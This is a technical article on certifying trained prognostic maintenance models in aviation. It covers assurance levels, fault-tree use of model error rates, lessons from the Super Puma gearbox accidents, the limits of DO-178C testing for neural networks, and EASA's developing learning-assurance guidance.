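Architecture can reduce the required assurance level as well as the probability of a failure condition. Under ARP4754B, the aircraft development guideline, engineers list the combinations of functions or items whose errors would together produce a failure condition. If an error in one member can produce the condition alone, that member takes the full level. If a catastrophic condition requires errors in two independent members, one can have Level A and the other at least Level C, or both can have Level B. For a hazardous condition, one can have Level B and the other at least Level D, or both can have Level C. A member's level cannot fall below what its other failure conditions require, and the probability limit for the combined failure stays the same.

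For the gearbox, a developer could pair a conventional oil-debris monitor, which has its own sensors, with a trained model that uses vibration data. The developer would build the monitor to Level A and the model to Level C. This is attractive because engineers have long experience developing simple thresholds to Level A, but almost none developing trained models to that level.

In its helicopter guidance, EASA applies similar reasoning to maintenance tasks, which ARP4754B does not grade. The applicant may ask for lower objectives if a fully independent inspection or monitor would also catch the damage, or if the damage is rare to begin with. For a catastrophic failure, "rare" means that the damage begins no more than 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, so the gear in the example would just qualify. EASA's worked examples give these values:

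| Undetected mechanical failure | Other protection | Limit for the monitoring system, per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Not enough to count | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Catastrophic | Damage shown to be rare, from experience with similar designs | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Hazardous | One independent opportunity to detect the damage | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Two or more opportunities, or one plus evidence that the damage is rare | 10⁻⁴ | C |

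The applicant must justify the relief. An inspection counts only if it falls within a period when it would clearly detect the damage. A claim that the damage is rare must hold for the rest of the product's life, including after changes to the maintenance programme. Suppose airlines have always replaced a bearing at 2,000 hours, and monitoring now lets them run it to 4,000. Their low damage rate comes from bearings with no more than 2,000 hours of use and may not hold for older ones.

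Independence between the model and its backup is hard to achieve. They clearly lose it if they use the same accelerometer, data link or parts database. Shared training data can undo it less visibly, because two models with different designs, trained on the same run-to-failure records, will tend to miss the faults that those records lack.

Even the mechanic's inspection may not be independent of the model, because developers often label training examples with inspection results. If inspectors cannot see cracks below the surface, the records list gears with such cracks as healthy, and the model learns to classify them as healthy. The value of c in the formula should therefore be the chance that the inspection finds the damage *given that the model has missed it*. If that chance is 0.5 rather than 0.9, the gearbox with p = 10⁻³ has an unannounced failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit.

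### Equipment on the ground

Much of the chain is usually on the ground, where the aircraft's certification rules do not directly apply. The FAA's AC 43-218 still ties the standards for transmission and analysis to the criticality of the monitored system, even if an office computer produces the prediction.

The circular defaults to "Critical" for mandatory tasks, such as airworthiness limitations, and for the engine condition monitoring that the rules require for twin-engine aircraft flying far from a diversion airport. It does not convert "Critical" into a level from A to E. A cautious applicant would probably start from the severity of the monitored system's failure and argue for a lower level. The design approval holder may also set a minimum performance standard for commercial devices on the ground.

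The FAA has an older and more specific text for helicopters, Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15) in AC 29-2C. Under its approach, an applicant for credit has to cover the installation of the equipment, both airborne and on the ground, the validation of the credit, and the instructions for keeping the system airworthy. Lougee (2002), in *HUMS*, picks out its special considerations for commercial ground equipment and software, and the mitigating actions that lower a function's criticality. (HUMS stands for health and usage monitoring system.)

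Ordinary computers and their operating systems are not developed to an assurance level, and the applicant cannot fix that afterwards. But the applicant can reduce the consequences of a computer error by adding an independent check on the results, such as a second, dissimilar computer or an inspection of the part. An FAA research report on commercial components in ground systems likewise uses hazard and vulnerability analysis to choose mitigations, and discusses encryption, authentication and access control for the data.

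Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, a consultancy's account of an FAA presentation, reports a plan to remove the references to independent verification and DO-178 from MG 15's material on ground-station software. The FAA expected to consult on the change in November 2016. EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring.

Above Level C, under EASA's replacement, the applicant should not rely solely on an unqualified commercial platform to process the data or decide whether to raise an alert, unless there is adequate independent verification. The application software that runs on the platform needs its own development assurance, with extensive testing that includes abnormal inputs. The airline then checks that the software behaves correctly on the airline's computers, and repeats the check after changing the processor or operating system. For a trained model,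 the airline could do this by rerunning a set of stored flights and comparing the estimates with reference values.

Gros and colleagues found no agreed method for setting the level of a condition-based maintenance function on airliners, so they proposed levels by analogy. On-board calculations would be Level C, the highest level given to flight recorders. For ground software, they used DO-278A, a software standard for air traffic systems that has its own scale. The part that assesses the aircraft's condition would be AL3, which is comparable to Level C, and the rest would be AL4, which is slightly less demanding.

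These levels are not based on a hazard assessment of any particular part, and they would be too low for a model that was the only protection against a catastrophic failure. The proposal makes more sense when combined with their suggestion of a fixed limit in hours at which maintenance happens whatever the model predicts.

*Certification of Engine Health Management Systems* (Rajamani and Waters, 2011) summarised a forthcoming SAE International standard, ARP5987, as a set of guidelines for choosing software assurance levels. The published standard, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Maintenance Credit*, prescribed no levels, and neither does its successor, ARP7122.

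The newest statement, a paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, covers AI tools that approved organisations, such as airlines and maintenance companies, use in their own work. It proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the paper proposes that the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

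This test distinguishes between a prognostic model's two outputs. The workshop can check a removal recommendation by taking the part apart, but nobody inspects a part forecast to last another 200 flights, and that forecast is the output that can do harm. An airline therefore could not avoid qualification by inspecting only the parts the model flags. Its mechanics would also have to inspect the parts the model clears, which would remove most of the reason for having it.

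### Whether a measured error rate belongs in a fault tree

The formula λ × p × (1 − c) represents a small fault tree. In a fault tree, analysts put the event they want to avoid at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They multiply probabilities where several independent events must occur together, and add them as an approximation where any one event is enough. Here the top event is a gear fracture without warning, which requires damage, a missed prediction and a missed inspection.

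Analysts have failure rates for sensors and cables, but they normally assign none to software and address its errors through the assurance level. There is a dispute over which treatment suits a trained model's errors. A developer can measure how often the model is wrong on test data, and the result looks like a failure rate.

Dalla Corte (2026) favors measurement in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division. For learned models that predict a quantity, the thesis proposes an "exceedance rate" based on how often the model's error is larger than a set threshold. It builds such performance requirements into the usual safety process of ARP4761A and ARP4754B, with a runway alignment system as the example. Durand and colleagues also favor measurement and would add an estimated failure probability to the usual development process.

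In EASA's helicopter guidance, the numerical limits apply to losses and malfunctions of the monitoring system that could prevent detection, while development assurance deals with design errors. EASA separately calls for "a qualitative evaluation" of how likely a working system is to detect the damage. The applicant should show "very high chances" of an alert at each review once the damage is clearly detectable, but EASA sets no figure for this.

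The exceedance rate measured on a test set can understate p, because it counts errors per prediction, whereas the fault tree needs missed warnings per damaged part. Suppose each part lasts 1,000 flights, the model makes one prediction per flight, and ten of those predictions have an unacceptable error. The exceedance rate is 1 per cent. If the ten errors always fall on the last ten flights before failure, the model misses the warning for every part and p is 1. Dalla Corte lists the conversion to a probability of failure per flight hour as future work. The measured rate also holds only for conditions like those in the test data.

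However, leaving p out of the fault tree ignores the damage that a model will miss even if its code contains no mistakes. Nobody can work out whether the gearbox meets 10⁻⁹ without estimating how often this happens. It is probably best to include p as a measure of detection performance, not as a software failure rate. The value used for p should be a cautious upper bound per damaged part, valid only within the operating domain. The developer should not use it to justify a lower assurance level, because the test that produced it cannot reveal a mistake that is also in the test data. Supporting a bound of 10⁻³ statistically takes a discouragingly large number of tests.

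### Two Super Puma gearboxes

Two helicopter accidents in the North Sea region give some idea of what p can be in practice. Both investigations concerned monitoring that was supposed to reveal a damaged gear in time, though neither concerned a forecast of remaining life.

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor gearbox of an AS332 L2 Super Puma broke up on a flight to Aberdeen, and the main rotor separated. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight second-stage planet gears in the gearing that drives the rotor. The only warning came 36 flying hours earlier, when a magnetic chip detector caught a metal particle. The operator and the manufacturer misunderstood each other about the particle, and nobody opened the gearbox. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox had also made debris less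 likely to reach the detector.

In this case the sensor worked and the warning came in time for a removal. The function failed at its last step, where people had to interpret the warning and act on it. A test that used only sensor data would score a prognostic model as fully correct in such a case.

The manufacturer removed the ring of magnets from the fleet, and inspections became stricter. On 29 April 2016, a planet gear of the same type broke in an EC 225 LP near Turøy in Norway, this time without warning. The rotor came off, and all 13 people on board died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) found that the crack had started at a tiny pit in the bearing surface and grown beneath it, shedding little metal. The vibration monitoring system could not detect fractures in these gears, and the chip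 detection system caught only 12 per cent of particles from that part of the gearbox.

At a capture rate of 12 per cent, it takes 55 particles to bring the system's chance of missing them all below 10⁻³. This rough calculation assumes that the system catches each particle independently, so its chance of missing all of n particles is 0.88ⁿ. The manufacturer later introduced a magnetic plug that raised the capture rate to 50 per cent, at which ten particles are enough. But a crack that grows under the surface may not shed ten particles before the gear breaks, and the investigators would not guarantee that the new plug could prevent a repeat.

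The helicopter had one monitor for vibration and one for debris, with separate sensors, but neither could detect the crack. During certification, the manufacturer had assumed that this kind of fatigue would flake metal off the surface and that somebody would find the metal before the gear failed. Monitors with separate sensors are not independent if one wrong assumption about the damage causes both to miss it.

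The case also shows how p can stay unknown for years. The certification rules required chip detectors but set no standard for their performance. According to the Norwegian board, nobody fully examined how well the system caught particles until after the second accident. Fewer than 10 per cent of the planet gears had reached their intended operating time, because workshops rejected them earlier for wear and damage. The manufacturer did not cut any of the scrapped gears open to look for hidden cracks. Doing so might have revealed cracks that engineers were missing, and the gears would also have been valuable training examples for a model.

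In *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, its response to the report, EASA asks readers to judge the actions taken after the 2009 accident by what people knew then. Searchers had not recovered several parts of the first gearbox, so the first investigation could not establish the root cause. EASA's point about blame is fair, but without a known root cause, any estimate of p made between the two accidents would have left out the failure that happened next.

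For the return to service, the manufacturer estimated the probability of an undetected fatigue failure at 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with the new measures in place. It based this on the service record of three helicopter models, one of which, the AS 332 L1, has a different gear design. The Accident Investigation Board Norway reports that without the L1 the estimate would have been 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than six times higher. This bears directly on the dispute over error rates, because a developer who chooses which records to test a prognostic model on can change its estimated error rate in the same way.

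The manufacturer also considered that the new measures would detect flaking of the bearing surface before failure with a probability above 95 per cent. If the probability of missing the damage, p, is 0.05 and there is no further check, flaking could begin at most once in 50 million flight hours without the failure rate exceeding 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The board recorded eight cases of flaking on the outer surface of these bearings between 2001 and 2016, in two helicopter models.

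So, besides better monitoring, the board recommended that EASA require that no failure inside a main gearbox lead to a catastrophe, since a warning system with enough efficiency and warning time might not be possible. If a gearbox met that rule, the hazard assessment would assign a less severe failure condition to a late prediction from any prognostic model monitoring it. The model would then need a lower assurance level, which a trained model has a better chance of reaching.

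## What requirements-based testing shows and where it fails for a trained model

The assurance level of airborne software determines which DO-178C objectives the developer must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level E has none.

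Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 of the 71 objectives as verification objectives. Much of the verification is requirements-based testing, in which engineers derive every test from a written requirement and test every requirement. The method works only if the software's intended behavior is written down, and nobody writes requirements for the internal workings of a trained model.

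### From a system requirement to the target computer

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes four development steps in DO-178. Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements and an architecture, and then into source code. Finally, they load the compiled program onto the target computer, which is the hardware in the aircraft.

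Take a brake computer with no learned component. It estimates the flights remaining by dividing the carbon thickness left by the average wear per flight. The steps might produce the following:

- **System requirement:** warn the maintenance staff before a brake reaches its wear limit.
- **High-level requirement:** raise an alert when 5 per cent or less of the thickness remains, or when the estimate is 20 flights or fewer.
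- **Low-level requirement:** divide the thickness by the average wear over the last 50 landings, compare both numbers with their limits, and set the alert.
- **Source code:** the lines that do this.
- **Executable:** the compiled program on the brake computer.

A reviewer checks each result against the one before it. The developer also keeps trace data, which link every requirement to the code that implements it and to its tests. The links must work in both directions, so an engineer can start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, notes that DO-178C made two-way tracing explicit and turned trace data into a separate record.

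Sometimes a developer needs a rule that isn't in any higher-level requirement. For example, the program would divide by zero if a brake showed no wear over 50 landings, so a programmer might make it repeat the previous estimate. Such a rule is called a derived requirement, and the developer must report it to the people doing the safety assessment. They would probably object to this rule, because a stuck sensor would also show no wear.

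Engineers then write tests from the requirements. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, often on either side of a limit. For example, with 50 flights remaining, a reading of 5 per cent must raise the alert and a reading of 6 per cent must not. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a reading of 130 per cent or no reading at all. The tester knows each expected result before running the software.

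### Coverage of three lines of code

A program can pass all these tests even if they never run some of its code. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. The alert in the example takes three lines:

```
alert = false
if thickness <= 5 or flights_left <= 20:
    alert = true
```

*Statement coverage* means that the tests execute every statement at least once. Here, one test with a thickness of 4 per cent and 10 flights left is enough. But the program would still pass this test if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or".

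*Decision coverage* means that the whole expression after "if" is true in one test and false in another. A brake with 4 per cent and 50 flights left makes it true, and one with 40 per cent and 400 flights left makes it false. These tests would catch the wrong "and", but not a programmer's failure to include the flights, because the thickness alone gives the right answer in both.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This takes a third test, with 40 per cent and 10 flights left, in which only the number of flights can trigger the alert.

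*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why the authorities settled on MC/DC. For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. In the software of five Level A airborne units, two decisions had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

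| Level | Objectives | Structural coverage | Fewest tests to achieve it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | MC/DC | 3 |
| B | 69 | Decision | 2 |
| C | 62 | Statement | 1 |
| D | 26 | Not required | – |

The biggest step is from Level D to Level C, which brings in low-level requirements and source code. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, Level B adds decision coverage, three objectives on compatibility with the target computer, and three on whether engineers can verify the requirements, architecture and code. Level B also requires many checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer performs them. Level A adds MC/DC and a check on any machine code that the compiler inserted without a direct counterpart in the source.

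If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the developer must find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be extraneous, meaning it traces to no requirement. The developer must not cover that code with a test written from the code itself, because the expected result would tend to be whatever the code already does.

### What the testing is for

The main purposes of requirements-based testing and its coverage analysis are to show that the software meets its requirements, handles abnormal inputs, and contains nothing unintended, and that the executable works on the target computer. Structural coverage is mainly for finding unintended functions. If a programmer has added a function that no requirement mentions, the requirements-based tests will probably not run it, and the coverage analysis will show the unexecuted code.

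DO-178C and its supporting documents explain few of the other objectives this clearly. Holloway and Graydon rewrote the guidance as a structured argument and often found no stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale, but its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary and disagreed about why. An applicant who wants to replace an objective for a trained model must show that the substitute serves the same purpose, which is difficult when there may be no agreed statement of that purpose.

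Holloway and Graydon also stress that DO-178C relies on sound system requirements. A developer who follows it may implement a bad requirement perfectly. For instance, the division in the brake computer assumes steady wear. If wear speeds up near the end, the program will make late predictions and still pass every test. But an engineer can read the formula and object to the assumption.

### A network with two neurons

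Now replace the division with a small neural network. The brake study described earlier used networks with twenty hidden neurons, but two are enough to show the problem. Each neuron multiplies the thickness t by a weight w and adds a constant b. If the result is positive, the program multiplies it by another weight v and adds it to the estimate:

```
rul = 0
for each neuron j:
    z = b[j] + w[j] * t
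    if z > 0:
        rul = rul + v[j] * z
```

Suppose these brakes last about 14 flights for every per cent of thickness. Training has given neuron 1 the values b = 0, w = 1 and v = 14, and neuron 2 the values b = 10, w = −1 and v = 20.

A tester enters a thickness of 50 per cent. For neuron 1, z is 50, which adds 14 × 50 = 700 flights. For neuron 2, z is −40, which adds nothing. The estimate of 700 flights is correct. This single test executes every line, and the "if" comes out both true and false. Since the "if" contains only one condition, the test achieves MC/DC, the criterion for Level A.

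At 2 per cent, neuron 1 adds 28 flights. But z for neuron 2 is now 8, which adds another 160. The network predicts 188 flights for a brake that has about 28 left.

In conventional software, this mistake would need its own code, such as an instruction to add 20 × (10 − t) flights whenever t is below 10. The test at 50 per cent would not execute that instruction, so the coverage analysis would expose it, and a reviewer would look for the requirement that called for it. In the network, the mistake consists of the numbers 10, −1 and 20. The same code runs whatever those numbers are, so structural coverage, which measures only which code has run, would not expose the mistake.

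The weights in this example are invented, but the result is typical. Dmitriev and colleagues cite research on deep neural networks in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 per cent of the code.

A programmer could write a separate "if" for each neuron. In the example, the tester would then have to try a thickness below 10 per cent, because neuron 2 contributes nothing above that. Writing separate "if" statements helps less in larger networks. With two inputs, twenty neurons of this kind can divide the possible inputs into as many as 211 regions, each with its own formula. A few tests may be enough to switch every neuron on and off, but they would cover only a few of those regions. An average of 200 such networks can have about eight million regions.

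### Tests without an expected result

A test also needs an expected result. For the conventional brake computer, a tester can work out that a brake with 10 per cent of its thickness left, wearing at 0.1 per cent per flight, should last 100 more flights. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) automatically generate tests from high-level requirements, including the checks that decide whether an output is right.

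The high-level requirement for the network is to predict remaining life. If a tester enters 40 per cent brake thickness after 500 flights, no single output is correct, because two brakes with those readings might last another 450 and 600 flights. A few inputs do have a clear answer. For example, the estimate should be zero at the wear limit. For most others, a requirement can only limit the size and frequency of errors, and a single test cannot show whether the model meets such a limit.

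Using the network's own recorded outputs as the expected results would not solve this, because it would repeat the mistake of writing tests from the code. The 188 flights at 2 per cent would then count as the correct answer.

Choosing test inputs is also a problem. In conventional testing, one value can represent a whole range if the requirements and the code treat every value in that range the same way. Readings of 50 per cent and 2 per cent are both valid inputs under the same requirement, but the small network is right for one and badly wrong for the other.

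Robustness testing has a similar gap. A range check in front of the network can reject a reading of 130 per cent, but it would accept 95 per cent thickness after 1,000 flights. Each number is plausible on its own, though the combination would be very strange for a brake that wears at the usual rate. The network will still return an estimate, and the requirements are unlikely to list every such combination as abnormal.

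### Weights that trace to no requirement

A network with two inputs, twenty hidden neurons and one output typically has 81 weights and constants. Training adjusts them all together, so an engineer normally cannot say which requirement a particular one implements. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map such values to specific functions and conclude that a developer cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for the model itself.

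One possible way around this is to treat the weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for data that influence the software without changing the executable, such as a configuration table. According to the FAA, the high-level requirements should then describe the structure of the data and, where applicable, the value of each element. An engineer can do this for a table of brake limits, but for a network they would have to justify why the 37th weight is 0.31 and not 0.35. The developer would also have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option for that reason.

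One proposal is to treat the trained model as the low-level requirements. The model's arithmetic is exact enough for a programmer to write code from it, and each line of code then traces to the model. DO-178C's supplement on model-based development has a similar arrangement for conventional models.

This solves the problem for the code but not for the model. Reviewers must now show that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level ones, which they cannot do by reading weights. Tests must also cover the low-level requirements, but nobody can list them. Level D avoids these difficulties because it has no objectives for low-level requirements.

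### What developers can still test in the usual way

The difficulties concern the learned behaviour, but much of the surrounding software is conventional. The preprocessing code converts units, rejects impossible readings, handles missing ones and puts the inputs in the right order. These steps can have exact requirements, and DO-178C applies to them without change. For example, ordinary tests would catch a program that swaps the thickness and the number of flights made.

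The inference code, which runs the network, also has an exact expected result. Developers can run the trained model on the computer where they trained it, run the inference code on the target computer with the same inputs, and compare the two outputs. The requirement sets how far the outputs may differ.

Delseny and colleagues leave implementation out of their analysis but list floating-point calculation and response times among the concerns it raises. Numerical accuracy needs particular care when developers compress a model to fit a small computer. Suppose they store each weight in 8 bits, with 256 possible values spread evenly from −32 to 32. Rounding can then change a weight by up to about 0.13. In the two-neuron network, changing the weight of 14 by that much would shift the estimate for a brake at 77 per cent by almost 10 flights.

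Timing is often easier to check for a neural network than for conventional software. A network with two inputs and twenty hidden neurons needs at most 60 multiplications per estimate, and 200 such networks need at most 12,000. The loops have a fixed length, so the maximum running time is easy to bound on a basic processor. But Dmitriev and colleagues warn that graphics processors and other many-core chips are a certification challenge in themselves.

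Tests on the target computer can show that the aircraft runs the model the developers trained, within the allowed tolerance and time, but not that the model predicts well. For the two-neuron network, the target computer passes the test at 2 per cent thickness if it returns 188 flights, whether or not that prediction is accurate.

Dmitriev and colleagues find that configuration management and quality assurance also carry over at every assurance level. The developer must be able to identify which weights are on which aircraft, and should control the training data in the same way, which can be far larger than the files that software projects usually manage.

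### The gap analysis of 2021

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* is the industry's formal statement of the problem. SAE International issued it on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988, and the European standards body EUROCAE published it as ER-022. Two committees, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, wrote it jointly. They reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems, assessed whether a typical machine-learning development process was compatible with them, and outlined what a new standard would need. Their scope included safety-critical systems on the ground, where many prognostic models run.

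The document identifies gaps and discusses possible approaches, but Dmitriev and colleagues note that it does not discuss specific objectives in detail. They go through the objectives one by one in their own paper, though only for Level D.

Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) had already reached a similar diagnosis in *AFE 87*, their report on a research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA. They wrote that the established processes require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the design, and that machine learning needs new approaches partly because it lacks such a specification. A month before AIR6988 appeared, Delseny and colleagues also listed "specifiability" and "verifiability" among seven main challenges.

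Five years later, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a mismatch between the iterative, data-driven way developers build learned systems and the fixed phases and documents of DO-178C and ARP4754A, the edition before ARP4754B. It cites a literature review which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural limits each met only some of the certification objectives, and that no single method was sufficient at every criticality level. After the gap analysis, the SAE and EUROCAE committees began drafting a separate development process for learned components.

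## The rules being written for learned functions in aviation

As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned components, and the joint standard from the SAE and EUROCAE committees is still a draft. Anyone who wants approval for a trained prognostic model has to work from guidance papers and project-specific agreements with the authority.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA chose to write general guidance before approving applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. The three engineers, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, want the two authorities to agree on a common process so that companies do not have to certify everything twice.

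### Learning assurance

EASA's main text is *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (2024). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. In a certification project, EASA can apply it through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant will handle an unusual feature. By May 2023, EASA was applying its first two AI concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not cover.

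The central concept is learning assurance. EASA defines it much like development assurance, except that the errors to find and correct are those in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new cases and be robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from the system requirements to the code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, the developer works down from the requirements through the data to a trained model, then back up by verifying that model. In the second, the developer works down by turning the model into software on a target computer, then back up by verifying it there.

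### The W-shaped process for a brake

The developer begins with the requirements for the model, including its accuracy and its operating domain. For a brake model, the domain might be one type of carbon brake on one type of aircraft, within a range of landing weights. EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article on the newest version of the concept paper. Although nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement, an engineer can check whether a particular brake is inside the domain for which the developer has evidence.

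The next step is data management. The developer divides the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for judging the final one. EASA expects written requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data, and a check that the data meet them. An applicant who left out incomplete histories, as in the brake study, would have to document the decision and show that it left no critical gap in the operating domain.

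During training, the developer keeps records that link each version of the model to its raw data, preparation steps and training run. The training computer and its software libraries need qualification only if the developer wants to use their reliability as evidence. EASA prefers developers to rely on them as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished, fixed model.

The developer then verifies the trained model, measuring its performance on independent data and testing its robustness. Objective LM-04 also requires the developer to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse the model could perform on new cases than on those already seen. For the network ensemble in the brake study, a bound might give, with 95 per cent confidence, the most by which the error over all brakes in the operating domain could exceed the error on the test brakes.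 The study had so few brakes that the bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

Researchers are still working out how to produce such bounds in practice. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes a two-year project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

Once the model has passed, the developer implements it. This means documenting every change between the trained model and the version that will run in service, and showing that none degrades the model's behaviour. For example, if storing the weights in 8 bits shifts the estimates, the developer has to report and justify the shift.

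The last step is verification on the target platform, which may be the brake control unit or a server on the ground. The evidence applies to that platform. If its hardware or software changes, someone has to work out which objectives the change affects, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

EASA also expects two kinds of explanation. Engineers and auditors need technical information to investigate the model's behaviour. A maintenance planner needs a much simpler explanation, such as a note that the estimate fell because the brake's wear rate doubled over the last 30 landings. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

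### AI levels and assurance levels

The "Level 1 & 2" in the concept paper's title refers to a separate scale for how work is divided between people and machines. The definitions below are from EASA's 2026 conference paper, and the brake examples are illustrations.

| AI level | Role of the system | Example for a brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or a link to a decision | Stores wear trends in an archive |
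| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Shows the planner an estimate (1A) or recommends a removal date (1B) |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Books the replacement, which the planner can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Books the replacement and orders the part without review |

Most prognostic functions would be at AI Level 1, since a planner reads the estimate and decides what to do. The letter in "1A" is unrelated to assurance level A. A forecast for a critical gear could be at AI Level 1 and still need assurance level A if nothing else protects the aircraft from a fracture. Assurance level E could be enough for a system at AI Level 3 that automatically replaces cabin reading lamps.

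A low AI level offers little protection against a late prediction, because the planner who formally makes the decision cannot see whether the gear is cracked and usually has no second estimate to compare with the first. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The assurance level and the AI level both affect the amount of work. A chapter of Issue 02 adjusts the objectives to the risk of the application, much as DO-178C does. In the newest version, according to the blog article, every applicant has to carry out the full initial analysis, which covers the intended use, safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other work, including learning assurance, increases with both levels. For instance, in the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller marks some of the ethics objectives as starting at AI Level 1 and others at AI Level 2.

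Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts are assurance Level C or lower and whose models are trained offline by supervised learning. A model for the hydraulic pump in the earlier example could qualify, because losing one pump is a major condition and so Level C. The gearbox model could not qualify if it were the only protection.

EASA also doesn't allow a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. This may not rule out pairing a Level C model with a conventional Level A monitor, since that arrangement is justified by independence, not by the model's small share of the system. But an applicant would be wise to get EASA's agreement before basing a design on it.

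### Proposed Issue 03

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The consultation page still offers only the proposed version. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists the main additions as AI Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (drawing conclusions from an explicit knowledge base).

These additions matter little to a fixed model that estimates brake life from past records, but more to the software around it. That software might use reinforcement learning to schedule brake replacements across a fleet, or symbolic AI to combine the estimate with a mechanic's findings. If it also books the work without review, it reaches AI Level 3.

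A proposal called "net safety benefit" could have a larger effect. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an AI system's assurance level could be reduced by one if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed floor, and an EASA board would decide each case. A prognostic model that finds damage that inspectors tend to miss seems a good candidate. If its failure condition is hazardous, the reduction might take it from Level B to Level C, where EASA is prepared to consider learned components.

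The same article describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to collect data. A prognostic model suits this well because the airline can keep its usual inspections, record the model's forecasts without acting on them, and compare the forecasts with the inspections when the parts come off.

### NPA 2025-07 and the missing second proposal

EASA is also turning its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. The draft responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not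 published its responses.

A second proposal is supposed to build this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the proposal's date, but the proposal had not appeared by September.

Predictive maintenance will probably fall within the new rules, mostly through the second proposal. EASA's plan for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, states that the agency intends to amend the regulation on continuing airworthiness, and lists maintenance organisations and the organisations that manage airworthiness for airlines among those affected. But NPA 2025-07 sets general requirements "rather than amending existing sector-specific regulations", as the regulatory team of the training company CAE writes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. An airline with a model on its own server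 would therefore have to wait for the second proposal to learn what changes in its maintenance rules.

EASA has published few examples of prognosis that show what it would expect. The maintenance uses in Waller's slides are visual inspection and troubleshooting. Issue 02 comes closer to prognosis, with a use case on controlling corrosion through inspections based on the aircraft's usage.

### ED-324 / ARP6983

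EUROCAE will publish the joint industry standard as ED-324, and SAE will publish it as ARP6983. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EUROCAE calls it the first international standard on best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Work on it has been slow. In August 2025 the two committees were aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting. They were then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot.

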